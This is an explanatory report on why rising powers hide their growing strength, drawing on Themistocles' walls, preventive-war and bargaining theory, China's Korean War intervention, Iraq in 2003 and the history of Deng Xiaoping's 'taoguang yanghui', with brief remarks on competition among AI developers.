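# Hiding Growing Strength to Avoid Provoking Rivals: China, Interwar Germany and Advanced AI

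## What it means to hide strength, and why a rising power might

In international politics, hiding strength means making rivals underestimate one's current or future capability. A rising power might do this to keep other states from arming, forming alliances or attacking while they can still stop it easily. The practice is ancient, but two well-known modern cases are Germany's secret rearmament after the First World War and Deng Xiaoping's guidance to Chinese officials around 1990, usually translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". Scholars dispute how much concealment Deng had in mind.

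### Themistocles and the walls of Athens

Thucydides, in Book 1 of his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, tells how the Athenians rebuilt their city walls after the Persian invasion of 480–479 BC. Sparta, then the leading power in Greece, sent envoys to ask the Athenians not to rebuild, and to help pull down the walls of other cities outside the Peloponnese. The envoys said that a returning Persian army might use a walled city as its base, as it had used Thebes, and they didn't mention their suspicion of Athens. Sparta's allies had urged it to send the envoys because they feared the new Athenian navy and the courage the Athenians had shown in the war.

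The Athenians followed the advice of Themistocles, the politician behind that navy, and sent the envoys straight home with a promise that an embassy would follow. He then left for Sparta alone. His fellow ambassadors were to stay behind until the wall was high enough to defend. The whole population, including children, was to work on it and tear down any building that could supply stone. In Sparta he did not ask for an audience. When officials asked why, he said he was waiting for his colleagues and was surprised they had not come.

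This did not work for long. Other travellers arrived with definite reports that the wall was going up, and the Spartans, who had trusted Themistocles out of friendship, "did not know how to disbelieve it". He told them to ignore rumour and send reputable men to look. When they did, he secretly sent word to Athens to keep the inspectors there, without open force, until he and his colleagues were safely home. After his colleagues reached Sparta with news that the wall was high enough, Themistocles finally took his audience and told the Spartans openly that Athens had a wall fit to protect its people, and that future embassies should assume the Athenians could judge their own interests. The Spartans showed no anger, though Thucydides reports their "secret annoyance".

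The story contains most parts of the strategy. Sparta could have interfered with the work, most easily while the wall was low. The vulnerable period in a build-up runs from its start until rivals can no longer easily stop it, and here it lasted as long as the construction. Thucydides says only that the Athenians finished "in a little while", and that the foundations, full of columns from tombs, still showed the builders' haste in his own day. Themistocles had to deceive the Spartans only until the wall was finished. They could even doubt him, as long as they responded by sending inspectors, because the journey gave the Athenians more time to build.

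The plan also included revealing the wall once it was built. A wall protects even against an enemy who doesn't know about it, but it can deter only an enemy who does. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* uses the term "clandestine capabilities" for military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. They lose much of their value once a rival learns of them and prepares, so a state can never safely announce them, even when they are ready, as it could with a wall.

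Plutarch's *Life of Themistocles*, written more than five centuries after the event, reports that most authorities had Themistocles trick the Spartans, but that the historian Theopompus had him bribe the ephors, Sparta's chief magistrates, not to oppose the wall. If Theopompus was right, the ephors knew about the wall and had agreed to allow it. Both versions end with a finished wall and a Spartan government that did nothing, so the outcome alone cannot show which is true. The same difficulty arises in nearly every later case. Rivals may fail to detect a build-up, detect it but not believe the evidence, or know about it and not oppose it, and concealment is irrelevant only in the last case.

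### What a rising power has to fear

Counterbalancing means offsetting a growing power by arming, forming alliances, denying it technology or attacking it early. Parent and Rosato (2015), in *Balancing in Neorealism*, found that over the past two centuries great powers have typically avoided alliances, and have consistently armed and imitated their rivals' military advances instead. If that is right, a state that hides its strength is mainly trying to delay its rivals' own arms programmes. Hiding a military advance also keeps rivals from imitating it.

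Theorists disagree about what triggers counterbalancing. Davide Fiammenghi sets out the main positions in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011). Kenneth Waltz held that states balance against power. Stephen Walt holds that they balance against threat, which includes both a state's strength and how its neighbours see its intentions. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that balancing is the most common response. On Waltz's view, a rising power has to hide its capability to avoid counterbalancing, whereas on Walt's it may be able to show its capability as long as others think it harmless. If Schroeder was right, some of the states that hid their strength were guarding against a reaction that would not have come.

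Fiammenghi proposes a curve relating a state's relative power to its security, meaning its chance of survival. At first, more power makes a state more secure because it deters attackers and attracts allies. Past a certain point, further growth makes it less secure because its allies defect and its opponents mobilise. If it keeps growing, it may become too strong for any state or group of states to defeat, and the others then stop resisting and side with it, which theorists call bandwagoning. Hiding strength is an attempt to get through the vulnerable period, when security is falling, before anyone reacts. Fiammenghi also suggests that a very strong state may instead avoid balancing by providing benefits to its opponents.

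The most dangerous reaction is a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects the target to be stronger later. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later" and distinguishes it from pre-emption, where a state strikes because it believes it is about to be attacked. In his account, the motive is strongest when the expected shift in power is large and looks permanent. A fast shift probably strengthens the motive, because it leaves the declining state little time to arm or find allies. The approach of a threshold such as a first nuclear weapon probably does too. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. But Bismarck, whom Levy quotes, compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and states often let a rival rise. Britain did not fight the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States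 did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them getting the bomb.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the now-standard explanation of why a rising state can't reassure its rivals just by promising restraint. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and both know that the growing one would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance in five years. Today it would accept a modest share. In five years it can demand most of the territory, and its neighbour will give way because fighting would leave it even worse off. The growing state can promise now never to make that demand, but no higher authority can enforce the promise, and both states can see that the growing one will have good reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. If the neighbour expects to lose enough power, relative to the harm it would suffer in a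 war, it does better to attack at once.

In Fearon's argument, neither state is aggressive by nature or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the neighbour fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect an invasion. Reassurance is therefore a weak remedy, since the neighbour could believe every word and still see what the new balance of power would allow. But the argument assumes that both sides foresee the shift, and a rising state can influence whether its neighbour does. A neighbour that does not see the shift coming has no reason to strike over it, so concealment serves the same purpose as a believable promise would, if one were available. Fearon mentions that the rising state can also act more openly, by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength.

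It is hard to say how often rising powers have reasoned like this. Levy complains that most case studies of preventive war focus on the state considering an attack and neglect the potential target, including whether it tried to buy time until the balance of power had shifted in its favor. He does note that German leaders before 1914 feared a repeat of 1807, when the British attacked Copenhagen and took the Danish fleet.

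Hiding strength also has drawbacks, which help to explain why states so often do the opposite. Strength that nobody knows about deters no one and wins nothing in a negotiation. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long describe a trade-off between showing secret capabilities for political advantage and concealing them to keep them effective in war. Formal models such as the one in Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) show that a strong state may sometimes do best by looking weak, but Fearon points out that a rising state may even seek a fight to prove that it is stronger than others realise. Secrecy can also limit practice with a weapon. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, James Holmes (2020) warns that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions is likely to disappoint, and may not work at all.

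Athens needed only enough strength to be safe behind its wall. A decisive lead is a much larger advantage, enough for its holder to overcome all opposition if it chose to. AI raises the question of hidden strength again because a developer might build such a lead with models that it uses itself and never releases. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's reasoning to this competition and argues that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

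### Hiding strength and its neighbours

Several other kinds of behaviour can leave rivals with a wrong or incomplete picture, and writers often run them together with hiding strength.

Hiding intentions means making rivals believe that one's aims are milder than they are, however much they know about one's capability. Some years after the affair of the walls, the island of Thasos broke with Athens and asked the Spartans to help by invading Attica, the Athenians' home territory. According to Thucydides, the Spartans promised to do so without telling the Athenians. They were hiding their plan to use an army that everyone already knew about. An earthquake and a revolt of the helots, their serf population, then prevented the invasion.

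A state keeps a low profile when it declines to display, boast of or use strength that others could observe if they looked. American warships of the Cold War are a rough example. Holmes recalls that the strategist Edward Luttwak compared them with Soviet ships and noticed that their designers stored missiles in silos inside the hull, where nobody on a quayside could see them. The American ships looked unimpressive but were far better than their Soviet counterparts. Their plain appearance was hardly a deliberate policy of modesty, though, since Luttwak counted it as a political disadvantage.

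Bluffing, the opposite of hiding strength, means making rivals believe that one is stronger than one is. The Soviet ships in the same comparison had the effect of a bluff, whatever their designers intended. Missiles, guns and antennae crowded the upper decks and made the ships look invincible, although Holmes thinks the Soviet fleet would probably have lost a real battle.

A state practises deliberate ambiguity when it lets rivals see that it has a capability but leaves them unsure how good it is. Holmes's example is the Chinese navy, which over two decades has put to sea a series of destroyers that resemble American ones, while Chinese leaders withhold the technical details. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the ships are as good as they look. They may underestimate or overestimate them, so ambiguity can conceal strength from one observer and bluff another. It can also lead a rival to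 waste money. Mahnken observes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure may provoke competitors into paying for defences against a capability they only half understand.

Keeping a low profile is the behavior most easily mistaken for hiding strength. If a country published honest figures and only avoided military parades, rivals who underestimated it made their own mistake, which is not evidence that concealment works. To show that a state hid its strength, one has to find something it concealed or lied about.

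### Judging a case

The same questions apply to each historical case, and to a leading AI developer:

1. What was hidden: the size of a force, its quality, how fast it was growing, or the plan behind it?
2. From whom?
3. For how long, compared with the vulnerable period?
4. Did the rival detect it and, if so, believe what it had found?
5. Did detection lead to action?
6. Would the outcome have differed without the concealment?

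The first five are fairly easy for the walls of Athens. Themistocles hid the progress of the work from the Spartan authorities for most of the construction. They heard about it before it was finished, half believed the reports, and only sent inspectors.

The last is much harder, and the evidence is mixed. Thucydides writes that the Spartans had meant to guide the Athenians' decision, not obstruct it, and that they felt very friendly towards Athens, which suggests that they might have let the Athenians build the wall openly. But Themistocles took the danger seriously enough to want Spartan inspectors held in Athens until he was home; Plutarch calls them hostages. The trick probably protected the Athenians from a modest risk of interference, not from an attack that would otherwise have come.

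## When hiding works in theory and when it invites attack

Fearon's argument gives a rising state a reason to hide its growth from its neighbours. But a neighbour that knows build-ups can be secret may attack a rival on suspicion alone. Game theorists have worked out roughly when each effect is stronger. They have also studied a different motive for hiding strength, which is to fight better if war comes. China's entry into the Korean War is the standard example.

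### Feigning weakness to win a war

In late September 1950, the United States had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, or go on and unify Korea. North Korean resistance had collapsed, so the main uncertainty was whether China would intervene. Slantchev recounts that American officials concluded the risk was negligible. China had not sent large forces south of the Yalu River, prepared Beijing for air raids or mobilised its economy. It had issued warnings, but through government newspapers and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted.

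Even in late November, the American Far East Command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in Korea, against more than 440,000 United Nations troops. There were over 300,000. They had come by roundabout mountain roads and hidden under camouflage during the day. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man stopped moving when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who didn't. On 24 November, General MacArthur launched an offensive that was supposed to get his troops home by Christmas, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

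The secrecy is puzzling if China wanted to keep the Americans out of North Korea, because 300,000 visible troops might have deterred them without a fight. Thomas Schelling, the strategist whom Slantchev quotes, thought it gave China "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

Slantchev argues that a strong state in a crisis wants two incompatible things. It wants its opponent to think it strong and concede more in bargaining, but if bargaining fails, it wants the opponent to have thought it weak and prepared badly. China had a particular reason to appear weak, since American air power could have destroyed its columns on the road.

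In his model, two states dispute a prize. The first knows whether it is strong or weak, and makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The second either accepts or goes to war, and can pay to mobilise extra forces before fighting. The expense is worthwhile only against a strong opponent, so the second state mobilises only if it thinks the probability that the first is strong exceeds some threshold, *q*. A strong state can make a large demand, which reveals its strength and leads to war against a prepared enemy if the demand is rejected. Or it can make the smaller demand that a weak state would make, which gets it less if the demand is accepted but lets it fight an unprepared enemy if the demand is rejected.

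In an example from an earlier version of the model, Slantchev has a strong state choose between demanding 91 per cent of the prize and demanding 45 per cent. The opponent rejects the large demand 70 per cent of the time, and the resulting war is worth 0.20 of the prize to the strong state. It rejects the small demand 27 per cent of the time, and the war is then worth 0.31. Both demands yield about 0.41 of the prize on average, and the strong state picks the small one about 30 per cent of the time.

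A strong state cannot feint every time. If all strong states made small demands, a small demand would no longer suggest weakness and the opponent would mobilise anyway. The simpler model puts the probability of a feint at (1 − *p*)*q* / *p*(1 − *q*) when *p*, the opponent's initial belief that it faces a strong state, is larger than *q*. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.4, that is 44 per cent. Feints become rarer as the opponent's initial suspicion grows (a sentence in Slantchev's 2009 manuscript has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear). They also become rarer as the damage from being caught unprepared grows, because an opponent with more to lose mobilises as a precaution. This is surprising, since a successful feint would gain the most when that damage is large.

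How well this fits Korea is open to dispute. Slantchev concedes that by November the Americans may have been impossible to deter without open Soviet support for China, in which case secrecy did not lose China a chance to deter them. Other scholars have argued that China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, or that China wanted the fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation.

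Unlike Themistocles, who hid Athens' wall to avoid a confrontation, China hid an army for a few weeks to win a battle, and its apparent weakness encouraged the advance it had wanted to prevent. A rising power that wants to avoid war takes the same risk whenever it looks weak, because its rivals may push it harder. Slantchev also warns that a state that has misled its opponent can no longer learn much from the opponent's confidence, since it created that confidence itself.

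### When to show a secret weapon

China's dilemma lasted a few weeks, but a state in a long peacetime rivalry faces a slower version of it. The political gains from revealing a secret capability can build up over years, while the war in which it would be used may never come. Green and Long argue that earlier scholarship, which mostly found that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities, underestimated these gains. In their account, a state should ask whether it has other ways to do the same job and whether the adversary could counter the capability after learning of it.

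*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives American examples from the Cold War. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet Union's command of its forces, including nuclear ones. The Americans had strong reason to keep it secret, because nothing else could replace it and the Soviets could probably have cheaply fixed the weaknesses it exploited. But in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet voice communications to prove that Moscow was lying. Revealing the ability to listen in was less risky, because it was useful but not unique and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow and reluctant to overhaul their procedures.

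A state can lose a major advantage when its secret gets out. In the 1960s the United States was secretly very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability.

Sometimes a state can show what a weapon does and hide how it does it. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the technology. The CIA had found no Soviet counter-stealth system by 1988. Holmes recommends the same approach for a weapon such as an anti-ship missile. Merely announcing a weapon is less useful, since a rival may dismiss the claim as a bluff.

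In *Correspondence*, a published reply to Green and Long with their response, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk of technological diffusion. A rival that learns of a capability may acquire one of its own as well as defend against it, and sometimes learning that the capability is possible is enough to make the rival try. A state that considers only countermeasures when deciding whether to reveal a capability would therefore reveal too much.

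*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives three reasons states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In all three cases the state wants to impress others, whereas a rising power that is still vulnerable often wants to seem unimpressive. Green and Long's Cold War examples come from a superpower whose main rival was already arming against it, so showing a little more strength was unlikely to create a new opponent. A state that others have not yet begun to oppose has more reason to conceal a capability, because revealing it could turn them into opponents.

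### Attacking a state that is building nothing

Concealment can invite attack when rivals know it is possible. *Known Unknowns*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), starts from the observation that many large shifts in power result from a state's choice to invest in arms, such as a nuclear programme. If others can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack is usually enough to deter it, and peace holds. If they can't, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present a finished weapon. Its rivals know about this temptation, so even if they are rational and read the evidence correctly, they may attack without conclusive proof, and sometimes they will attack a state that is building nothing.

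This report's own example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Debs and Monteiro's model. An established state and a rival share a prize worth 100 in each of two periods, and the established state currently gets 70. A war today would settle both periods, and the established state would win it with probability 0.7. If the rival completes a build-up first, that probability falls to 0.3. Fighting in either period reduces the established state's payoff by 20.

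War today is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the established state. Suppose it can see that its rival is building up. To buy peace, the rival can hand over the whole prize today, worth 100. But in the second period the rival will concede no more than the established state could get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Peace is worth at most 110, so the established state attacks. A rival that foresees this has good reason not to start a visible build-up.

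Whether the established state attacks depends on the size of the shift in power. If its later chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the best peace would be worth 130 and it would not attack. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, ran a two-stage bargaining game in the laboratory and also found fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller.

Now suppose the build-up is hidden. The rival leaves the current division alone in the first period whether or not it is building. Peace is worth 140 to the established state if the rival isn't building, because the division stays the same, and 80 if it is (70 today and 10 later). If the established state assigns probability *s* to a build-up, peace is worth 140 − 60*s*, which falls below 120 once *s* exceeds one third.

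An established state thinks there is a one-half chance that its rival is building up, but its intelligence finds nothing. How far its suspicion should fall depends on how many build-ups its intelligence detects, assuming it never raises a false alarm. Among 100 such rivals, 50 are building. If intelligence detects 80 per cent of build-ups, it catches 40 and misses 10. Of the 60 rivals with a clean record, 10 are then builders, so suspicion falls to one sixth and peace holds. If intelligence detects only 40 per cent, it misses 30. Of the 80 rivals with a clean record, 30 are then builders, so suspicion falls only to 0.375 and the established state attacks, even though 50 of those 80 are innocent. The break-even detection rate is 50 per cent, which leaves suspicion at one third.

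Whether hiding is worthwhile depends on the rival's payoffs. Suppose war also reduces the rival's payoff by 20, while building up does not reduce it. The rival gets 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 if it is attacked, 60 if it shows restraint and peace holds, and 120 if it builds up secretly and succeeds.

| Share of build-ups detected | Suspicion after finding nothing | Established state's response to a clean record | Rival's average payoff if it does not build | Rival's average payoff if it builds |
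|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.375 | Attack | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 0.286 | Peace | 60 | 72 |
| 80% | 0.167 | Peace | 60 | 56 |

Secret building is worthwhile only when the detection rate is between 50 and 75 per cent. In that range, intelligence is good enough to reassure the established state but still misses many build-ups. At 80 per cent, the risk of getting caught outweighs the potential gain. Hiding gains nothing at 40 per cent, because the established state attacks whether or not it finds evidence. The range is much wider for a rival that attracts less suspicion to begin with. If initial suspicion is below one third, the established state will not attack without evidence, however poor its intelligence is, and hiding is worthwhile at any detection rate up to 75 per cent.

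But these figures unrealistically hold the initial suspicion fixed. An established state that knows secret building is worthwhile should expect more of it. At a detection rate of 40 per cent, every rival would build if the established state never attacked after a clean search. If it always attacked after one, no rival would build, provided building cost anything at all. The only stable outcome is a mixture, in which the rival sometimes builds and the established state sometimes attacks after finding nothing. Suspicion after a clean search then equals the threshold of one third, so two out of three of these attacks hit an innocent state. If the established state's loss from war were 10 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to one fifth and the proportion would rise to four out of five. Debs and Monteiro reach the same conclusion in their own model, where the more effective preventive war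 is, the more likely states are to launch it against targets that are not arming.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded later that month. In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991.

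Debs and Monteiro argue that a moderate suspicion was enough for the Americans to go to war, because fighting a much weaker state seemed much less damaging than living alongside a nuclear-armed Iraq, and inspectors could miss a programme. In terms of the example, the threshold was low and the clean search did not bring suspicion below it.

This theory only partly explains why the absence of a programme failed to protect Iraq. It assumes that the attacker weighs the evidence fairly, but the US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that American agencies had overstated much of theirs, and many officials had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. A government already set on war would have disregarded a search that found nothing, however good it was. Iraq is therefore better evidence that a state can suffer a preventive attack over a programme it doesn't have than that the attacker reasoned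 as the theory describes.

Sarah Kreps has a similar worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that the danger comes largely from a long period before AGI arrives, when capabilities are ambiguous and states may miscalculate.

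### Stalling and hedging

The example allows for only one search and one decision. In practice, a build-up takes time, and an established state watches for signs of it throughout. One such sign is a rival dragging out negotiations, as Themistocles did in Sparta.

Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models a rising state that stalls while it gathers strength. The other side sees the delay but not its cause, which may be innocent, such as illness or bureaucracy. In Dong's illustrative values, an innocent state suffers an accidental delay 45 per cent of the time. If a rising state always stalls, one delay then raises the other side's suspicion that it faces a rising state from 31 to 50 per cent. Under Dong's formulas, if the rising state's payoff from war would grow from 0.35 to 0.75 of the prize, the other side starts to prefer fighting when its suspicion reaches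 50 per cent.

A rising state that starts below 31 per cent therefore gets through one delay safely. Between 31 and 50 per cent, the other side fights after any delay because it can't be sure of the cause. This uncertainty makes war more likely, since the other side would have tolerated a delay it knew was accidental. Repeated delays usually raise suspicion further, so the tactic works only for a limited time.

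Dong compares two negotiations involving Japan. In January 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan effective control over vital functions of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded poor health and a full schedule to limit the talks to three meetings a week. His staff spent about an hour of each three-hour meeting serving tea and cigarettes. Meanwhile the Chinese leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. By early May both countries had asked Japan to drop the harshest group of demands, and it did.

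In 1903, Russia was negotiating with Japan over Manchuria and Korea, and took 52 days to send its first counter-proposal. Russian officials blamed the Tsar's holiday, the Empress's illness and the need to consult the viceroy in the Far East. The Japanese put up with the delays for some months, then decided that Russia was using the time to reinforce Manchuria, and went to war in February 1904.

Dong explains the difference by Japan's expectation that Russia, but not China, would grow stronger. That seems plausible, though two cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it. Part of the Japanese military wanted to use force in 1915, so some people in Tokyo had lost patience with the delay, and the government may have held back for reasons other than trust. China was also gathering foreign support, which it could do by leaking a document, whereas an arms programme is harder to conceal while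 stalling in negotiations.

Besides waiting or attacking, an established state can use limited containment, short of war, against a rising one. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, considers an established state that is unsure whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. If it rewards every friendly gesture with full cooperation, a hostile rising state has every reason to make such gestures until it is strong. Yoder finds that limited containment reduces this incentive. The rising state's cooperation then becomes better evidence of good intentions, good enough to dissuade the established state from preventive war even when the coming shift in power is large.

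Yoder's result concerns hidden intentions more than hidden strength, but it matters for both. In the example, a hidden build-up is dangerous because a stronger rival will take almost everything. Better evidence about the rival's aims would make the established state less afraid of a build-up it could not see. The drawback is that the established state contains some states that meant no harm.

### Which assumptions do the work

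The worked example has a single rival, payoffs that both sides know, and an attack that is likely enough to succeed and decisive if it does. Each of these assumptions makes preventive war look more attractive than it often is.

A state with several rivals has to consider how a war with one would affect its position against the others. Suppose this raises the cost of war from 20 to 40. The established state then attacks only if its suspicion exceeds four sevenths, so if its suspicion starts at one half, it would stay at peace even without intelligence. But the target may also have several rivals, and that can make war more likely. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam wanted Iran to keep believing that Iraq might have banned weapons. The openness that might have reassured the United States would have exposed his weakness to Iran.

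The assumption about payoffs is at least as important. The established state in the example knows that a stronger rival will leave it with 10. If it thought that half of all such rivals would keep the old division, peace with a secret builder would be worth 110 on average and the threshold would rise to two thirds. This illustrates Walt's point about threat. Hiding intentions can therefore partly replace hiding strength, though it may suddenly stop working if one aggressive act changes what the neighbours expect.

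The assumption that an attack would succeed is probably the most fragile of the three. If winning a war settled only the present period and the rival finished its build-up anyway, war today would be worth 60 (70, less 20 in war losses, plus 10 later). Even peace with a known builder is worth 80, so the established state would never attack, however strong its suspicion. Real attacks fall between lasting success and no lasting effect, since bombing a facility may delay a programme by years or only by months. The attacker also has to know what to hit. A rising state that fails to hide a programme's existence can still protect it by hiding its location or by spreading it over more sites than an enemy could destroy.

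## Deng Xiaoping's guidance: what was said and what it meant

"Hide your strength, bide your time" is an English translation of *taoguang yanghui*, a four-character phrase credited to Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978 until the early 1990s. The Chinese is vaguer than the English, which sounds like a plan for getting through a vulnerable period. There is little record of Deng using the phrase.

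### The four characters

In *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, Yang Wenchang (2011), a vice foreign minister in the late 1990s, translates the phrase literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity", which mentions neither strength nor time. Yang traces the first half to Xiao Tong, a prince of the Southern Dynasties (AD 420–589), who used it to describe sages withdrawing from public life. The second half dates from the Song dynasty (960–1279), when writers used it to mean self-cultivation in pursuit of accomplishment.

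In ordinary use, though, the phrase did suggest waiting. Zhang Qingmin, a foreign-policy specialist at Peking University, writes in an article published in Japanese, *「韜光養晦、有所作為」政策の含意とその意義* (2009), that few Chinese knew the phrase before it became attached to foreign policy. Those who used it, he writes, generally meant the tactic of concealing one's talents until the right moment.

A senior Chinese foreign-policy official explained Deng's guidance with a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The defeated warlord Liu Bei takes refuge with his rival Cao Cao and spends his days growing vegetables to seem unambitious. When Cao Cao remarks that the only heroes in the land are Liu Bei and himself, Liu Bei drops his chopsticks in alarm and blames a clap of thunder. Cao Cao gradually stops suspecting him, and Liu Bei gets away and founds a kingdom. Liu Bei is mainly hiding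 his intentions, since he has hardly any strength left to hide and Cao Cao already thinks highly of his ability.

### A bad three years

Deng gave his advice when the Chinese government had reason to feel isolated and threatened. On 4 June 1989 the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. The next day President George H. W. Bush suspended arms exports to China and visits between military leaders. The European Community followed on 27 June, and in July the G7 leaders jointly condemned the crackdown. Communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and in December the Soviet Union dissolved. Doshi's history of Chinese grand strategy, *The Long Game*, calls Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse a "trifecta" that turned the United States, in Chinese eyes, from a quasi-ally into a powerful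 and ideologically threatening adversary.

Some of Deng's best-known advice comes from a talk to the party's leaders on 4 September 1989, *With Stable Policies of Reform and Opening To the Outside World*. He opened by saying that he wanted to discuss when and how he should retire, so the talk was partly guidance for his successors. According to Zhang, he told them to stay calm and not to hurry. He said it would be a success for socialism if China had basically modernised by the middle of the next century, but they should not brag about it, because that would bring trouble on them. He wanted China to become more modest as it developed.

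In another talk, Deng discussed developing countries that wanted China to lead them. He refused, saying that China was not strong enough and would gain nothing from it. But he added that China could not do nothing in international affairs and had to "accomplish something" (*yousuo zuowei*).

### Did Deng say it?

Neither talk contains *taoguang yanghui*. Yamazaki (2018) studied the phrase's origins in detail in *中国外交における「韜光養晦」の再検討* and found that it appears nowhere in Deng's *Selected Works*. Some reference works credit the phrase to his successor, Jiang Zemin, and say there is no evidence that Deng ever used it.

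This is wrong on both counts. Yamazaki notes that the party's official chronology of Deng's life records him using the phrase once, in April 1992. In a common English translation of a remark from that year, Deng says that China will have more influence abroad, and can become a great power, only after some years of hard work "without drawing attention". Those last words probably translate *taoguang yanghui*, which may be why English-speaking writers overlooked the phrase. Yamazaki places the remark during Deng's tour of southern China, but the official *Excerpts from Talks Given in Wuchang, Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shanghai* (1992) date the tour's talks from 18 January to 21 February, so an April remark came after the tour.

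The chronology is imperfect evidence because the party published it in 2004, when the phrase was already famous as Deng's. But others attributed the phrase to him, or to the party leadership, well before Jiang's published use of it. In May 1991 an author at a party school in Wuhan described it as a policy of the leadership. That September *The New York Times* reported that Deng was said to have used it, and in November a Hong Kong magazine included it in a list of his maxims. A former Chinese diplomat recalled that a Foreign Ministry report had quoted it within about six months of Tiananmen, although Yamazaki could not obtain the report to check.

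The phrase usually comes in a list of maxims. All the versions below include "observe calmly", "secure our position" and "cope with affairs calmly", or close equivalents, but they differ in the parts that matter most for the argument over what Deng meant.

| Version | *Taoguang yanghui* | "Accomplish something" | "Never take the lead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng's talk, September 1989 | No | No | No |
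| Hong Kong magazine, November 1991 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign Minister Qian Qichen's entry in a dictionary of Deng's thought, 1994 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qian's speech, December 1995 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu Huaqiu, a senior diplomat, in the *People's Daily*, July 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Qian gave his 1995 speech at a Foreign Ministry symposium on Deng's diplomatic thought, and Zhang treats it as the most authoritative source for the list. A year earlier, Qian had summarised Deng's diplomatic thought without using the phrase. Officials now often quote *taoguang yanghui, yousuo zuowei* as one saying of Deng's, but Yamazaki found no record of Deng combining the two halves. The earliest example he found was in a 1994 article by Qu Xing, a professor at the Foreign Ministry's college. So Deng almost certainly used the phrase *taoguang yanghui*, but other people put the doctrine together.

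Jiang's only use of it in his selected works is in a speech to China's ambassadors on 28 August 1998. That date appears in the contents list of the official English edition, *Selected Works of Jiang Zemin, Volume II* (2012), and in The Japan Times' *Jiang pushed history in Japan ties* (2006), a report on the text's publication. Some accounts date the speech to 1999, but there was no conference of ambassadors that year. China Daily's *President outlines foreign policy* (2004) describes the 2004 gathering of envoys as the first since 1998.

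### What the translations add

In *Soft Way to Consolidate Hard Power* (2011), Chen translates the phrase as "hide our capacities and bide our time" and ends the list of maxims with "doing something worthwhile". He points out that the Pentagon's version ends with "never claim leadership" instead. The Hong Kong magazine's 1991 list ended the same way, so the Pentagon may have translated a different list rather than quoted selectively. It also knew about the other half of the saying, since its 2002 report on Chinese military power, according to Yamazaki, described China's policy as *taoguang yanghui, yousuo zuowei*.

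Chas Freeman, who interpreted for President Nixon on his 1972 visit to China, proposed "do not show off" as the correct translation. Zhang agrees, and objects that "bide our time" suggests waiting to strike back, which he thinks Deng did not intend. But Zhang's own account of how people used the phrase includes waiting for the right moment, so "bide" is defensible. "Strength" seems too narrow for "brightness", which also covers fame and talent, and it makes the advice sound more military than it was.

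The choice matters because "hide our capacities" describes hiding strength, whereas "do not show off" describes only a low profile.

### From Jiang to Xi

Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, used the phrase in at least three speeches, in 2003, 2006 and 2009. He gave the last in July, at a conference of ambassadors, officials and managers of state-owned firms, which is the subject of China Brief's *China’s 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*. There he changed the wording to "uphold *taoguang yanghui* and actively accomplish something". Adding "uphold" to the first half and "actively" to the second left the phrase open to different readings. Doshi emphasises "actively" and dates the start of a new strategy to the change, while Yang emphasises that Hu "insisted on" the old guideline.

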